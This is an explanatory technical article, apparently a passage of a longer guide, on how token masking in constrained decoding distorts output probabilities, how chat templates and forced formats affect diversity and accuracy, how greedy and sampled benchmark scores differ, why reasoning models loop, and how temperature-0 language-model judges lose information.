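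Tokens rarely line up with the units of a grammar, which makes the first step harder. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar for logical formulas with the operators "bvand", "bvor" and "bvlshr". If the model has written only "bv", the parser has not yet received a complete operator. A second component, the lexer, tracks the individual letters and determines that only these three operators remain possible. Poor alignment between tokens and grammar can significantly lower accuracy, according to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024).

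### Why masking distorts the probabilities

A mask blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid text, but it does not adjust for how likely the model is to produce a valid text after each allowed token. Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Without the mask, only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of its continuations after B are. Valid texts that begin with A then make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of its output, and valid texts that begin with B make up 10%. A's correct share of the valid texts is therefore 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, but the mask allows both tokens and leaves A's share at 90%.

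Masking gives A a probability of 90%. It allows both tokens because both can lead to valid texts, but after A it restricts the model to the rare valid endings. Texts that had a combined probability of 0.9% now make up 90% of the output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this amplification to the decoder committing to a beginning even when the most probable endings for that beginning are all errors.

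To get the shares right, a decoder would have to weight each token by its prospects:

correct share of t = p(t) × v(t) / Σ_u p(u) × v(u)

Here v(t) is the probability that the model, generating without constraints after token t, produces a valid text. Masking in effect sets v(t) = 1 for every token it allows. The correct weights preserve the ratios between the probabilities of valid texts, which is the goal in *AdapTrack* (2025). If the model assigns one valid text three times the probability of another, the decoder should produce it three times as often.

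The distortion can reduce variety. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a model writes five binary digits, and all 32 strings are equally probable. The grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Under a mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. The entropy falls from 4.1 bits to 3, equivalent to going from 17 equally likely strings to 8.

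The mask can also increase variety. Suppose, in the example with A and B, that A has a hundred equally likely valid endings and B has one. Two correctly weighted samples would be identical about 84% of the time, because most would be the single text that begins with B. Two samples drawn under the mask would be identical less than 2% of the time. The mask favours beginnings that often lead to invalid texts, so its effect on variety depends on how many valid endings those beginnings have.

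### Methods that restore the correct shares

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the developer discards every invalid text. The remaining texts occur in exactly the right proportions. In the example with A and B, this takes about nine attempts per valid text, but the method becomes impractical if the model follows a format only once in 10,000 attempts.

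Grammar-aligned decoding tries to reach the same distribution with less waste. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one such method, ASAp, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024. ASAp starts with estimates of v that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample shows that a beginning leads to an invalid text. The estimates improve with each sample, but the decoder has to learn them again for each new request.

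Özgü and colleagues do this work in a preparation stage before decoding. Their method, SHIM, samples 1,000 texts without masking for each grammar and checks which are valid. It then trains a small model to estimate v from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During decoding, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas, sampling at temperature 1. They measured the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's correct probability and the probability the method gives it. It is 0 when the two distributions match, and 0.47 for the five-digit example, using natural logarithms. With masking alone, the divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so the distortion was negligible for some grammars and large for others. The simpler version of SHIM, a logistic regression, matched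 or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp.

ASAp did worse than plain masking on most of the grammars. However, the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it required so much computation, so the results don't show how well it does once its estimates have settled. On a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, it took about 84 minutes to generate one text.

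Another approach is to change the model. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask in place during reinforcement learning and rewards complete texts, so training accounts for how each token affects the text that follows.

### What is known about variety under a mask

These experiments use KL divergence to measure how closely a method follows the model's own distribution, not how diverse its output is. A method that matches the model perfectly has a divergence of 0 even if the model always writes nearly the same thing. Özgü and colleagues say their correction keeps the output diverse, but they report only divergences and running times. They also calculate the divergence only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples, so it can miss a strange text that masking often produces but the model would almost never write freely.

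It follows from the arithmetic that masks can change diversity, but any estimate of how much they reduce it in ordinary use, such as for story ideas in a JSON field, is an inference from these results. A tester could measure the effect directly by sending one prompt many times with and without the mask at the same temperature, removing the JSON punctuation, and counting the different ideas. The prompt has to request JSON in both cases, because changing the prompt can itself alter the answers.

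### Chat templates and diversity

A chat template, the set of markers around each turn of a conversation, also imposes a format, but on the input, so the model can still write any token in its reply. Evidence that templates reduce diversity is therefore not evidence about token masks.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared full chat templates with bare instructions on five chat models and nine tasks. For six tasks on everyday knowledge or stories, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. For the other three (news, travel and book recommendations), they sampled 1,024 answers, had GPT-4o label each with a topic, place or title, and calculated the entropy of the labels. They used a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9 throughout.

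The bare instruction produced more diverse output than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows embedding distances for three tasks, with the template's figure first.

| Model | Sentences from given words | Factual questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.38 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
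| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.43 | 0.21 / 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.37 |

The effect was largest for stories, where removing the template roughly doubled the distance for three of the five models. It was small when the prompt supplied the words to use, which leaves less room for variation. By the paper's definition, the entropy results can't exceed 1, but some are above 4, so it is safer to rely on their order than on their exact values.

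Yun and colleagues also tested several sizes of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off. Bare instructions gave more diverse answers at every size, so using a larger model in this family did not remove the effect.

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, or kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both changes recovered some diversity, but the bare instruction still produced the most diverse output. With the full template, entropy was also lower over the first 50 tokens, and raising the temperature increased diversity less. They conclude that the model learned during training to associate a conversation's layout with a narrow style of answer, which would make templates one cause of mode collapse.

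Some of the added variety is probably worse output. A chat model given an instruction without a chat template may treat it as text to continue and stray from the task, as base models do. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a chat template and tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 39% to 24%. A reward model used to pick the best of up to 32 answers also scored those written with the template higher. On programming problems, however, the model did better without the template, solving 30% instead of 16%.

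The same researchers trained another copy of the model on instructions without a template. This copy avoided the drop in arithmetic, solving 44% of the problems, which suggests that the drop came from the mismatch between training and use. Its diversity was 0.72 on factual questions, against 0.50 for the model with the template, but only 0.40 against 0.36 on short stories.

### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

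In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text, a prompt that requests a format, and JSON mode, which makes a model return valid JSON. They assumed that JSON mode uses constrained decoding. The results include large losses in accuracy on reasoning tasks and a large gain on a multiple-choice task.

| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
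| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school arithmetic | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, joining last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, school arithmetic | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, joining last letters | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, medical diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

In the second task, the model takes the last letter of each of several names and joins them together. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on this task is explained by the order of its fields. In JSON mode, it always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it had to answer before reasoning. A mask that enforced the order of the fields would have prevented this. With a newer setting that enforces a complete schema (the list of required fields), GPT-4o mini joined letters with 86.1% accuracy, slightly above its 83.1% in free text. Its accuracy on arithmetic was still a little lower with the schema, at 91.7%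 against 94.6% in free text.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself does no harm when the prompt, the grammar and the expected format all match. Their proof fixes the reasoning and considers the correct answer Y, which the grammar must allow. If Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t on the way to Y, then

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

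Each Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and the mask removes 20% of the probability at one step, its probability becomes 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

This is compatible with the distortion described above, because one argument compares masking with free writing, counting every invalid text as wrong, and the other compares it with correct weighting. Suppose the only correct answer in the example with A and B is the single text that begins with B. Free writing and masking both produce it 10% of the time, so masking is no worse than free writing, but correct weighting would produce it 92% of the time.

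Most of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which almost guarantees that a mask won't lower accuracy. If the unmasked greedy answer is already valid, the mask never removes a token that greedy decoding would have chosen, so the text stays the same. If the answer is invalid, it already counts as wrong, so the mask can only help. The gain can be large. When the prompt asked Gemma 2 9B for arithmetic answers in JSON, only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs followed the format, and its accuracy was 0%. With a mask that enforced the format and also required a non-negative whole number, its accuracy was 86.7%. The model could already do the arithmetic, since it scored 83.6% when it reasoned in free text and a second model formatted the answer.

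They counted answers in the wrong format as failures, even if a person could easily read them. Correct JSON inside a code block failed, for example. They defend this on the grounds that the prompt had specified the exact format, and a mask for that format would also rule out the code block.

A mask can also supply information about the answer. In the letter task, Nguyen and colleagues tested a mask that required exactly four letters, one for each name. In one case, a model found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", which the mask turned into "oyaa". When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely first, this kind of constraint raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. The correction helps a user who wants the right answer, but it hides the mistake from someone studying the model's errors.

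In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of the prompt separately from that of the mask. They tested six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

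They also tried to recover answers from badly formatted outputs, which explains much of why their results differ from those of Nguyen and colleagues. Masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Most of the mask's advantage disappears when invalid outputs are not automatically counted as wrong.

| Study | What changed between conditions | Treatment of badly formatted answers | Main result |
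|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | The prompt, and in JSON mode the decoding too | A language model extracted the answer | Reasoning often got worse, classification often held up or improved |
| Lee and colleagues | The prompt and the mask, separately | A fallback method looked for the answer | Most of the loss came from the prompt |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The mask, with the prompt fixed | Counted as wrong | Accuracy stayed the same or improved |

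The three studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models can reason much worse inside JSON than freely, and they too attribute the difference to the prompt and the output format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *The Format Tax*, three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt requested a format.

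Masks can still greatly reduce accuracy in some cases. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer in XML, another data format, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the fields with placeholder text instead of solving the problem. It did slightly better with JSON than with free text. The researchers suspect that its training covered JSON but not the other formats.

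Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to formats that affect only presentation. In programming, a grammar can also rule out code that would fail. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the constraint matches the target language, a small model (Gemma 2 2B) benefits more than a large one (Qwen2.5 32B).

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason and answer in ordinary text, then convert the result in a second request. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as free text for most models, though Llama 3 8B occasionally made conversion errors. Lee and colleagues compared the two-step method with the one-step method and found that it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a formatted answer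 improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that needs only one request. The model writes freely until it tries to end its answer, and the decoder then switches on the mask for a short JSON answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens on average. On the letter task with four-letter masks, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON, 71.0% with the single request and 71.3% with two steps. Qwen3 8B did best inside JSON, scoring 79.6%, compared with 76.4% with the single request and 73.5% with two steps, so the remedy is worth testing on the model in question.

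These experiments measured accuracy, but the two-step method should also help preserve variety. A developer can sample the free answers and use greedy decoding only for the conversion. By then the answer is already written, so the mask should remove little probability and cause less distortion. The conversion can still discard variety if different answers fit the same field value, as when "probably safe" and "safe" both become "safe". Saving the free text alongside the JSON preserves that difference for later analysis.

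## Scoring a model on benchmarks with greedy and with sampled answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Most evaluations collect a single answer per task, and many use greedy decoding to keep comparisons between models fair. Greedy decoding also produces better answers than random sampling on many tasks. But other ways of measuring what a model can do can give very different scores.

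### Three scores from the same probabilities

The greedy score is the share of questions the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. The mean sampled score is the average score over many sampled runs, which estimates the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the questions. For a selected score, the model generates k sampled answers per question and one of them is chosen, so the score depends on the selection method as well as the model.

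Majority voting extracts the final answer from each of the k samples and takes the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency when the samples contain written reasoning. Pass@k is less strict because it counts a question as solved if any of the k samples is correct, in effect using the answer key to choose among them.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions with one-token answers, and the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. On the second question, three wrong answers each have a probability of 0.2. On the third, one wrong answer has a probability of 0.9.

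| Score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Mean sampled | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 47% |
| Majority vote, very large k | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Pass@10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 88% |

Greedy decoding and a large vote agree here because each answer is a single token. They can disagree when the model reasons before answering. Suppose it can reach the answer 7 by three lines of reasoning with probability 0.2 each, and the answer 9 by one line with probability 0.4. If greedy decoding follows the most probable line, it answers 9. A vote counts only the final answers, so 7, with a combined probability of 0.6, usually wins.

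With two possible answers and an odd k, the chance that the vote is correct is

Σ C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where q is the one-sample rate. For q = 0.6 and k = 9, this is 0.73. For q = 0.4, it is only 0.27, because voting makes a wrong majority more reliable too. Pass@k never falls as k grows, so it can't reveal this problem.

### Where greedy decoding beats the average sample

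*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with plain sampling at temperature 1 on seven benchmarks. It tested GPT-4 Turbo and open-weight chat models from the Llama 3, Yi-1.5, Qwen2 and Mistral families. The table gives the greedy score, then the mean sampled score, for three of the models on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Samples per item | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
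|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 16 | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 16 | 80.1 / 75.2 | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 |
| MixEval (short factual answers) | 16 | 89.2 / 88.8 | 74.6 / 72.5 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 32 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 128 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
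| HumanEval (programming) | 128 | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Across all seven models in the main comparison, the greedy score was higher in 32 of 42 cases, including every case in arithmetic and programming. This is the best evidence that deterministic decoding can improve a single answer. (One of the 32 is doubtful, since another table in the paper gives Qwen2 7B a greedy MMLU score of 61.0.)

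Some of the differences between greedy and sampled scores are too large to be luck. For Llama 3 8B on HumanEval, the best of the 128 sampled runs scored 18.3 points more than the worst. The worst run can't have scored above the mean of 31.8, so the best scored at most 50.1. Greedy decoding scored 58.5, which is higher than any sampled run.

AlpacaEval is the main exception. Six of the seven models did better there under sampling, though by no more than 2.4 points. Song and colleagues point out that half of AlpacaEval's requests seek information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging, and that AlpacaEval's tasks are simpler. Results from WildBench, the seventh benchmark, partly support the idea that the kind of task matters. Llama 3 8B scored about the same either way on creative tasks (42.2 greedy, 42.4 sampled), but its coding score fell by a third under sampling,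 from 24.1 to 16.0. But Qwen2 7B also did much worse under sampling on creative tasks, so the kind of task doesn't fully explain the differences. It also doesn't explain why Llama 3 8B did better under sampling on multiple-choice questions.

The decoding rule can also change which model appears better. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B was slightly ahead of Llama 3 8B under greedy decoding and behind it under sampling. Song and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to measure how well the greedy and sampled rankings of models agreed. The values ranged from 0.71 for GSM8K to 0.92 for AlpacaEval. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.71 means that the two rankings order about one pair of models in seven differently.

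The size of these losses may differ in other settings, for two reasons. First, temperature 1 without a cut-off is a harsh test because it keeps the whole tail of unlikely tokens. Song and colleagues cite a study by Renze and Guven that found no significant effect of temperatures between 0 and 1 on multiple-choice questions. Second, stronger models lost less. On GSM8K, sampling lowered the scores of the 0.5-, 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 by about 55%, 42% and 14% from their greedy scores, and GPT-4 Turbo's by less than 1%.

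### Why one random digit can be expensive

Song and colleagues say they don't know why greedy decoding usually scores higher than sampling. Troshin and colleagues offer part of an explanation. At many points in a text, several tokens would do equally well, but in the middle of a calculation there may be only one correct number, and everything after it depends on that number.

They define the sampling risk at a given point x as

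risk(x) = R(x) − Σ_v p(v) × R(x, v)

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x leads to the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. R(x, v) is defined the same way, but with token v inserted first, and p(v) is the probability of drawing v. In the football-boots example, if the only options were 20 (the correct, greedy choice) with probability 0.7 and 30 (a wrong choice) with probability 0.3, the risk would be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

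The chance that sampling introduces an error grows with the number of places where only one choice is correct. If a solution contains eight numbers and the model gives each correct number a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding gets all eight right, while sampling does so with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A story has few such places, which is consistent with Llama 3 8B's nearly equal scores with greedy and sampled answers on creative tasks.

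Troshin and colleagues looked for risky positions in 100 correct arithmetic solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had produced with greedy decoding, examining the points where its top token was a whole number. At some of these points, often where the model's uncertainty was high, a random draw tended to make the answer wrong. Because every greedy answer was correct, R(x) was always 1 and the risk could never be negative, so the experiment could not have found a position where a random draw corrects a wrong greedy answer. Such positions must exist if sampling sometimes solves problems that greedy decoding fails.

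A greedy answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, as an example from Song and colleagues shows. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and the problem asks how many he can miss before the cost per class attended exceeds $10. He must attend six, so he can miss four. Qwen2 7B's greedy answer was 4, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the model reached its greedy answer by calculating that each class costs $6 and then subtracting 6 from 10, which happens to give the right number. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would mark it correct.

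### What selection adds

Song and colleagues also measured how Llama 3 8B scored when one answer was selected from its samples. Two reward models each selected an answer, and an "oracle" with access to the benchmark scores selected the best one. For questions with a correct answer, the oracle's score is equivalent to pass@k.

| Benchmark | Greedy | Mean sampled | Picked by a reward model | Picked by the oracle |
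|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 16 samples | 26.8 | 29.2 | 30.0 and 31.2 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Redux, 32 samples | 47.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 and 63.9 | 90.3 |
| GSM8K, 128 samples | 67.6 | 64.4 | 84.2 and 85.7 | 98.3 |
| HumanEval, 128 samples | 58.5 | 31.8 | 60.4 and 62.2 | 92.1 |

In arithmetic, sampling alone scored slightly below greedy decoding, but selecting among the sampled answers scored well above it. In programming, selecting from 128 programs with a reward model scored only two to four points higher than a single greedy program. The oracle's score of 92.1 shows that the samples usually included a correct program, but the reward models often failed to pick it. Their results did not keep improving with more samples.

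The oracle's score matters in practice only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, so pass@k is a sensible measure for code. It is nearly meaningless for multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random among four options 32 times would pick the correct one at least once 99.99% of the time, and would therefore get a higher oracle score than Llama 3 8B.

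Song and colleagues conclude that small models can match or surpass GPT-4 Turbo. The oracle figures do exceed GPT-4 Turbo's on three of these benchmarks, and the reward models' figures do on GSM8K. However, GPT-4 Turbo's figures are its mean sampled scores, so the small models get up to 128 attempts while GPT-4 Turbo gets only one. The comparison shows developers what a small model can achieve with extra computation, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally able.

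### Reasoning models that get stuck

The models in that study mostly gave fairly short answers. Reasoning models write thousands of words of working before they answer, and greedy decoding can make them fall into a loop, as it did with GPT-2.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens or words appeared at least 20 times. The results here are for eight of the models at temperature 0.

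| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose, and most models looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how a loop under greedy decoding can continue until the output reaches its length limit. A model that loops before finding the answer gets no credit, so its greedy score partly measures its tendency to loop.

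Greedy decoding is only part of the cause of looping. The OpenThinker3 models learned from text written by QwQ-32B, which rarely loops. Pipis and colleagues took a failed solution from an OpenThinker3 model, cut it off just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B made progress even under greedy decoding, so the looping comes largely from the probabilities that the smaller model learned.

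Their explanation is that some steps are hard to learn. Suppose the teacher model takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and repeats an earlier fact with probability 0.3. A student model that can't distinguish the correct step from four others splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Repeating the earlier fact is easy to learn, so the student can still match the teacher's probability of 0.3. Repetition is then the most probable option, and greedy decoding always chooses it.

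Sampling gets out of this loop quickly because the student does something else 70% of the time. But the student takes the correct step only 14% of the time, so it may wander for a long while. Similarly, the real OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but their answers remained much longer than their teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and suggest changing the training.

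Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can cause worse performance and endless repetition. It recommends a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, and its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that lower settings may cause looping or poor results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Recommended temperatures for reasoning models usually lie between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

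With some newer models, testers may no longer be able to choose between greedy and sampled answers. According to a post on software developer Vincent Schmalbach's blog, which cites Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept but ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in a request, so setting the temperature to 0 has no effect. For such models, it makes sense to report the mean score over sampled answers, with enough runs per question to show the spread.

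### Does greedy evaluation hide ability?

Joshi and colleagues argue that decoding with several samples can add 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy or of success at following instructions. They mostly compare one greedy answer with a selection from many samples, which can show that sampling plus selection is useful, but not how much of the gain comes from sampling.

Joshi and colleagues had models label reviews and Reddit comments for sentiment and sarcasm, then compared the greedy label with the majority label from 16 samples at temperatures such as 0.7. For most models, the majority label was 8 to 22 points more accurate. The gain was greatest when the model was moderately uncertain, and small when its samples nearly always agreed or were spread almost evenly over the labels.

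Gains this large are surprising for such short answers. If each label were one token, sampling would favour the same label as greedy decoding, and a large vote would reproduce the greedy result. Voting can systematically beat greedy decoding only if the model can reach the same label in several ways, such as through different wordings. Joshi and colleagues suggest something like this, describing cases where the correct label has most of the total probability but greedy decoding follows a different path. They also suggest that voting can approach certainty when the one-sample rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. With two labels, this is wrong for rates below 0.5. At 0.3, a vote of nine samples is correct only about 10% of the time.

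The reporting is another reason for caution. The caption for the main accuracy curves still contains the word "Placeholder". In the text, Llama 3 8B is an example of a model that might gain about 20 points on sentiment, but in another caption its gain is about 6. The colour scale in the plots that vary temperature and sample count also starts at zero, so these plots can't show where a single sampled answer does worse than a greedy one. Song and colleagues usually found that it does worse.

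The experiment on InstruSum, a benchmark of news articles with instructions for summarising them, raises the problem of selection more directly. An instruction might request two sentences about the financial impact of an event. Joshi and colleagues score each summary from 0 to 1 on five points:

- whether its content matches the article and a human-written reference summary, as judged by a language model
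- whether its length is right
- whether it mentions the required names or keywords
- whether it avoids forbidden phrases
- whether it has the requested style and format.

A summary succeeds only if it reaches a threshold on all five criteria. A model could easily fail with its greedy summary and succeed with another that has nearly the same probability. But if the same criteria are also used to choose among the samples, the result is close to pass@k. Suppose each sampled summary has a 30% chance of success. With eight independent samples, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, and a selector that uses the success criteria will find it, even though the average summary is no better.

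To separate the two effects, a tester would also report the success rate of one sampled summary, and then select among the eight with a rule that isn't used in the scoring. Some selection would be fair in a real product, since software can check length and keywords before a user sees the summary. The software normally couldn't compare the content with a human-written reference, because a user who had one wouldn't need the model's summary.

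## Using a model at temperature 0 to judge and label text

Researchers also use language models to grade answers, pick the better of two answers, or label documents, for instance by marking each post as hostile or not. Developers use such judges to score benchmarks and to decide whether a reply is harmful. The spread of grades that a judge might give contains information about the text, even though random variation looks like a defect when the goal is measurement. Greedy decoding discards this information.

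### Why analysts choose temperature 0

A judge model at temperature 0 mostly gives the same grades when run again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Greedy decoding can also make individual labels more accurate. Suppose a judge gives the label "hostile" a probability of 0.7 and is well calibrated, meaning that 70% of the posts given this probability are hostile. The greedy label is always "hostile", so it is right 70% of the time. A label sampled from the judge's probabilities is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. An analyst who needs one label per post and asks only once should therefore prefer the greedy label.

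Counting greedy labels can give the wrong total. If 1,000 posts each have a 0.7 probability of being hostile, about 700 are hostile, but greedy decoding labels all 1,000 as hostile. Sampling one label per post gives a total of about 700, though it mislabels more individual posts. Adding up the probabilities gives 700 without sampling.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at temperature 0. They ran 16 of them several times on the same pairs of answers to measure consistency. They also showed all the judges each pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose the first answer half the time.

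The most consistent judge was Qwen 3 8B, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of pairs in which one answer is objectively better, it chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable but useless. But consistency doesn't cause bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and favoured one position only about 54% of the time.

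Agreement between different judges doesn't prove that they are accurate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas and reached the same verdict 82% of the time, but each agreed with people about 64% or 65% of the time. Two people agreed 44% of the time, so it isn't clear whose verdicts were better. The two models may have agreed more often because they had learned similar preferences.

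### What the most probable grade leaves out

Suppose a judge grades two items on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives item X a 4 with probability 0.51 and a 5 with probability 0.49. It gives item Y a 4 with probability 0.51 and a 1 with probability 0.49. Greedy decoding gives both items a 4, but their mean grades are far apart:

X: 0.51 × 4 + 0.49 × 5 = 4.49

Y: 0.51 × 4 + 0.49 × 1 = 2.53

If the analyst sampled one grade for each item, X would get the higher grade 74% of the time and tie the rest of the time. The greedy grade is also sensitive to small shifts in probability. If a small change in the prompt moved 0.02 of Y's probability from 4 to 1, its greedy grade would fall from 4 to 1, while its mean would fall only from 2.53 to 2.47.

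Analysts can often calculate the mean grade without sampling. If each grade is a single token and the software returns token probabilities, one request per item is enough.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the mean is a better measure than the most probable grade. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, two datasets in which people had marked the better answer. In one test, four judges graded each answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point for giving the better answer the higher grade and half a point for a tie. The table gives the accuracy of judges that graded without first writing out their reasoning.

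| Judge | RewardBench, most probable grade | RewardBench, mean grade | MT-Bench, most probable grade | MT-Bench, mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

The mean grade was more accurate than the most probable grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable grades tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean chose the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, nearly all of the 4-point gain. On a finer scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most probable grades still tied on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%.

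The mean helped less when the judge was given both answers and chose between them, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench only from 89.7% to 90.5%. The two methods were about equally accurate at ranking whole lists, although the paper's abstract claims a consistent advantage for the mean.

A mean also hides how much the grades vary. An item that always gets a 3 has the same mean as one that gets a 1 half the time and a 5 the other half, but only the second is controversial. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) points out that human ratings of the same text also vary, so a single grade can't represent them fully. For labels with no numerical order, such as "news", "opinion" and "advertising", a mean makes no sense, and the analyst has to keep the separate probabilities.

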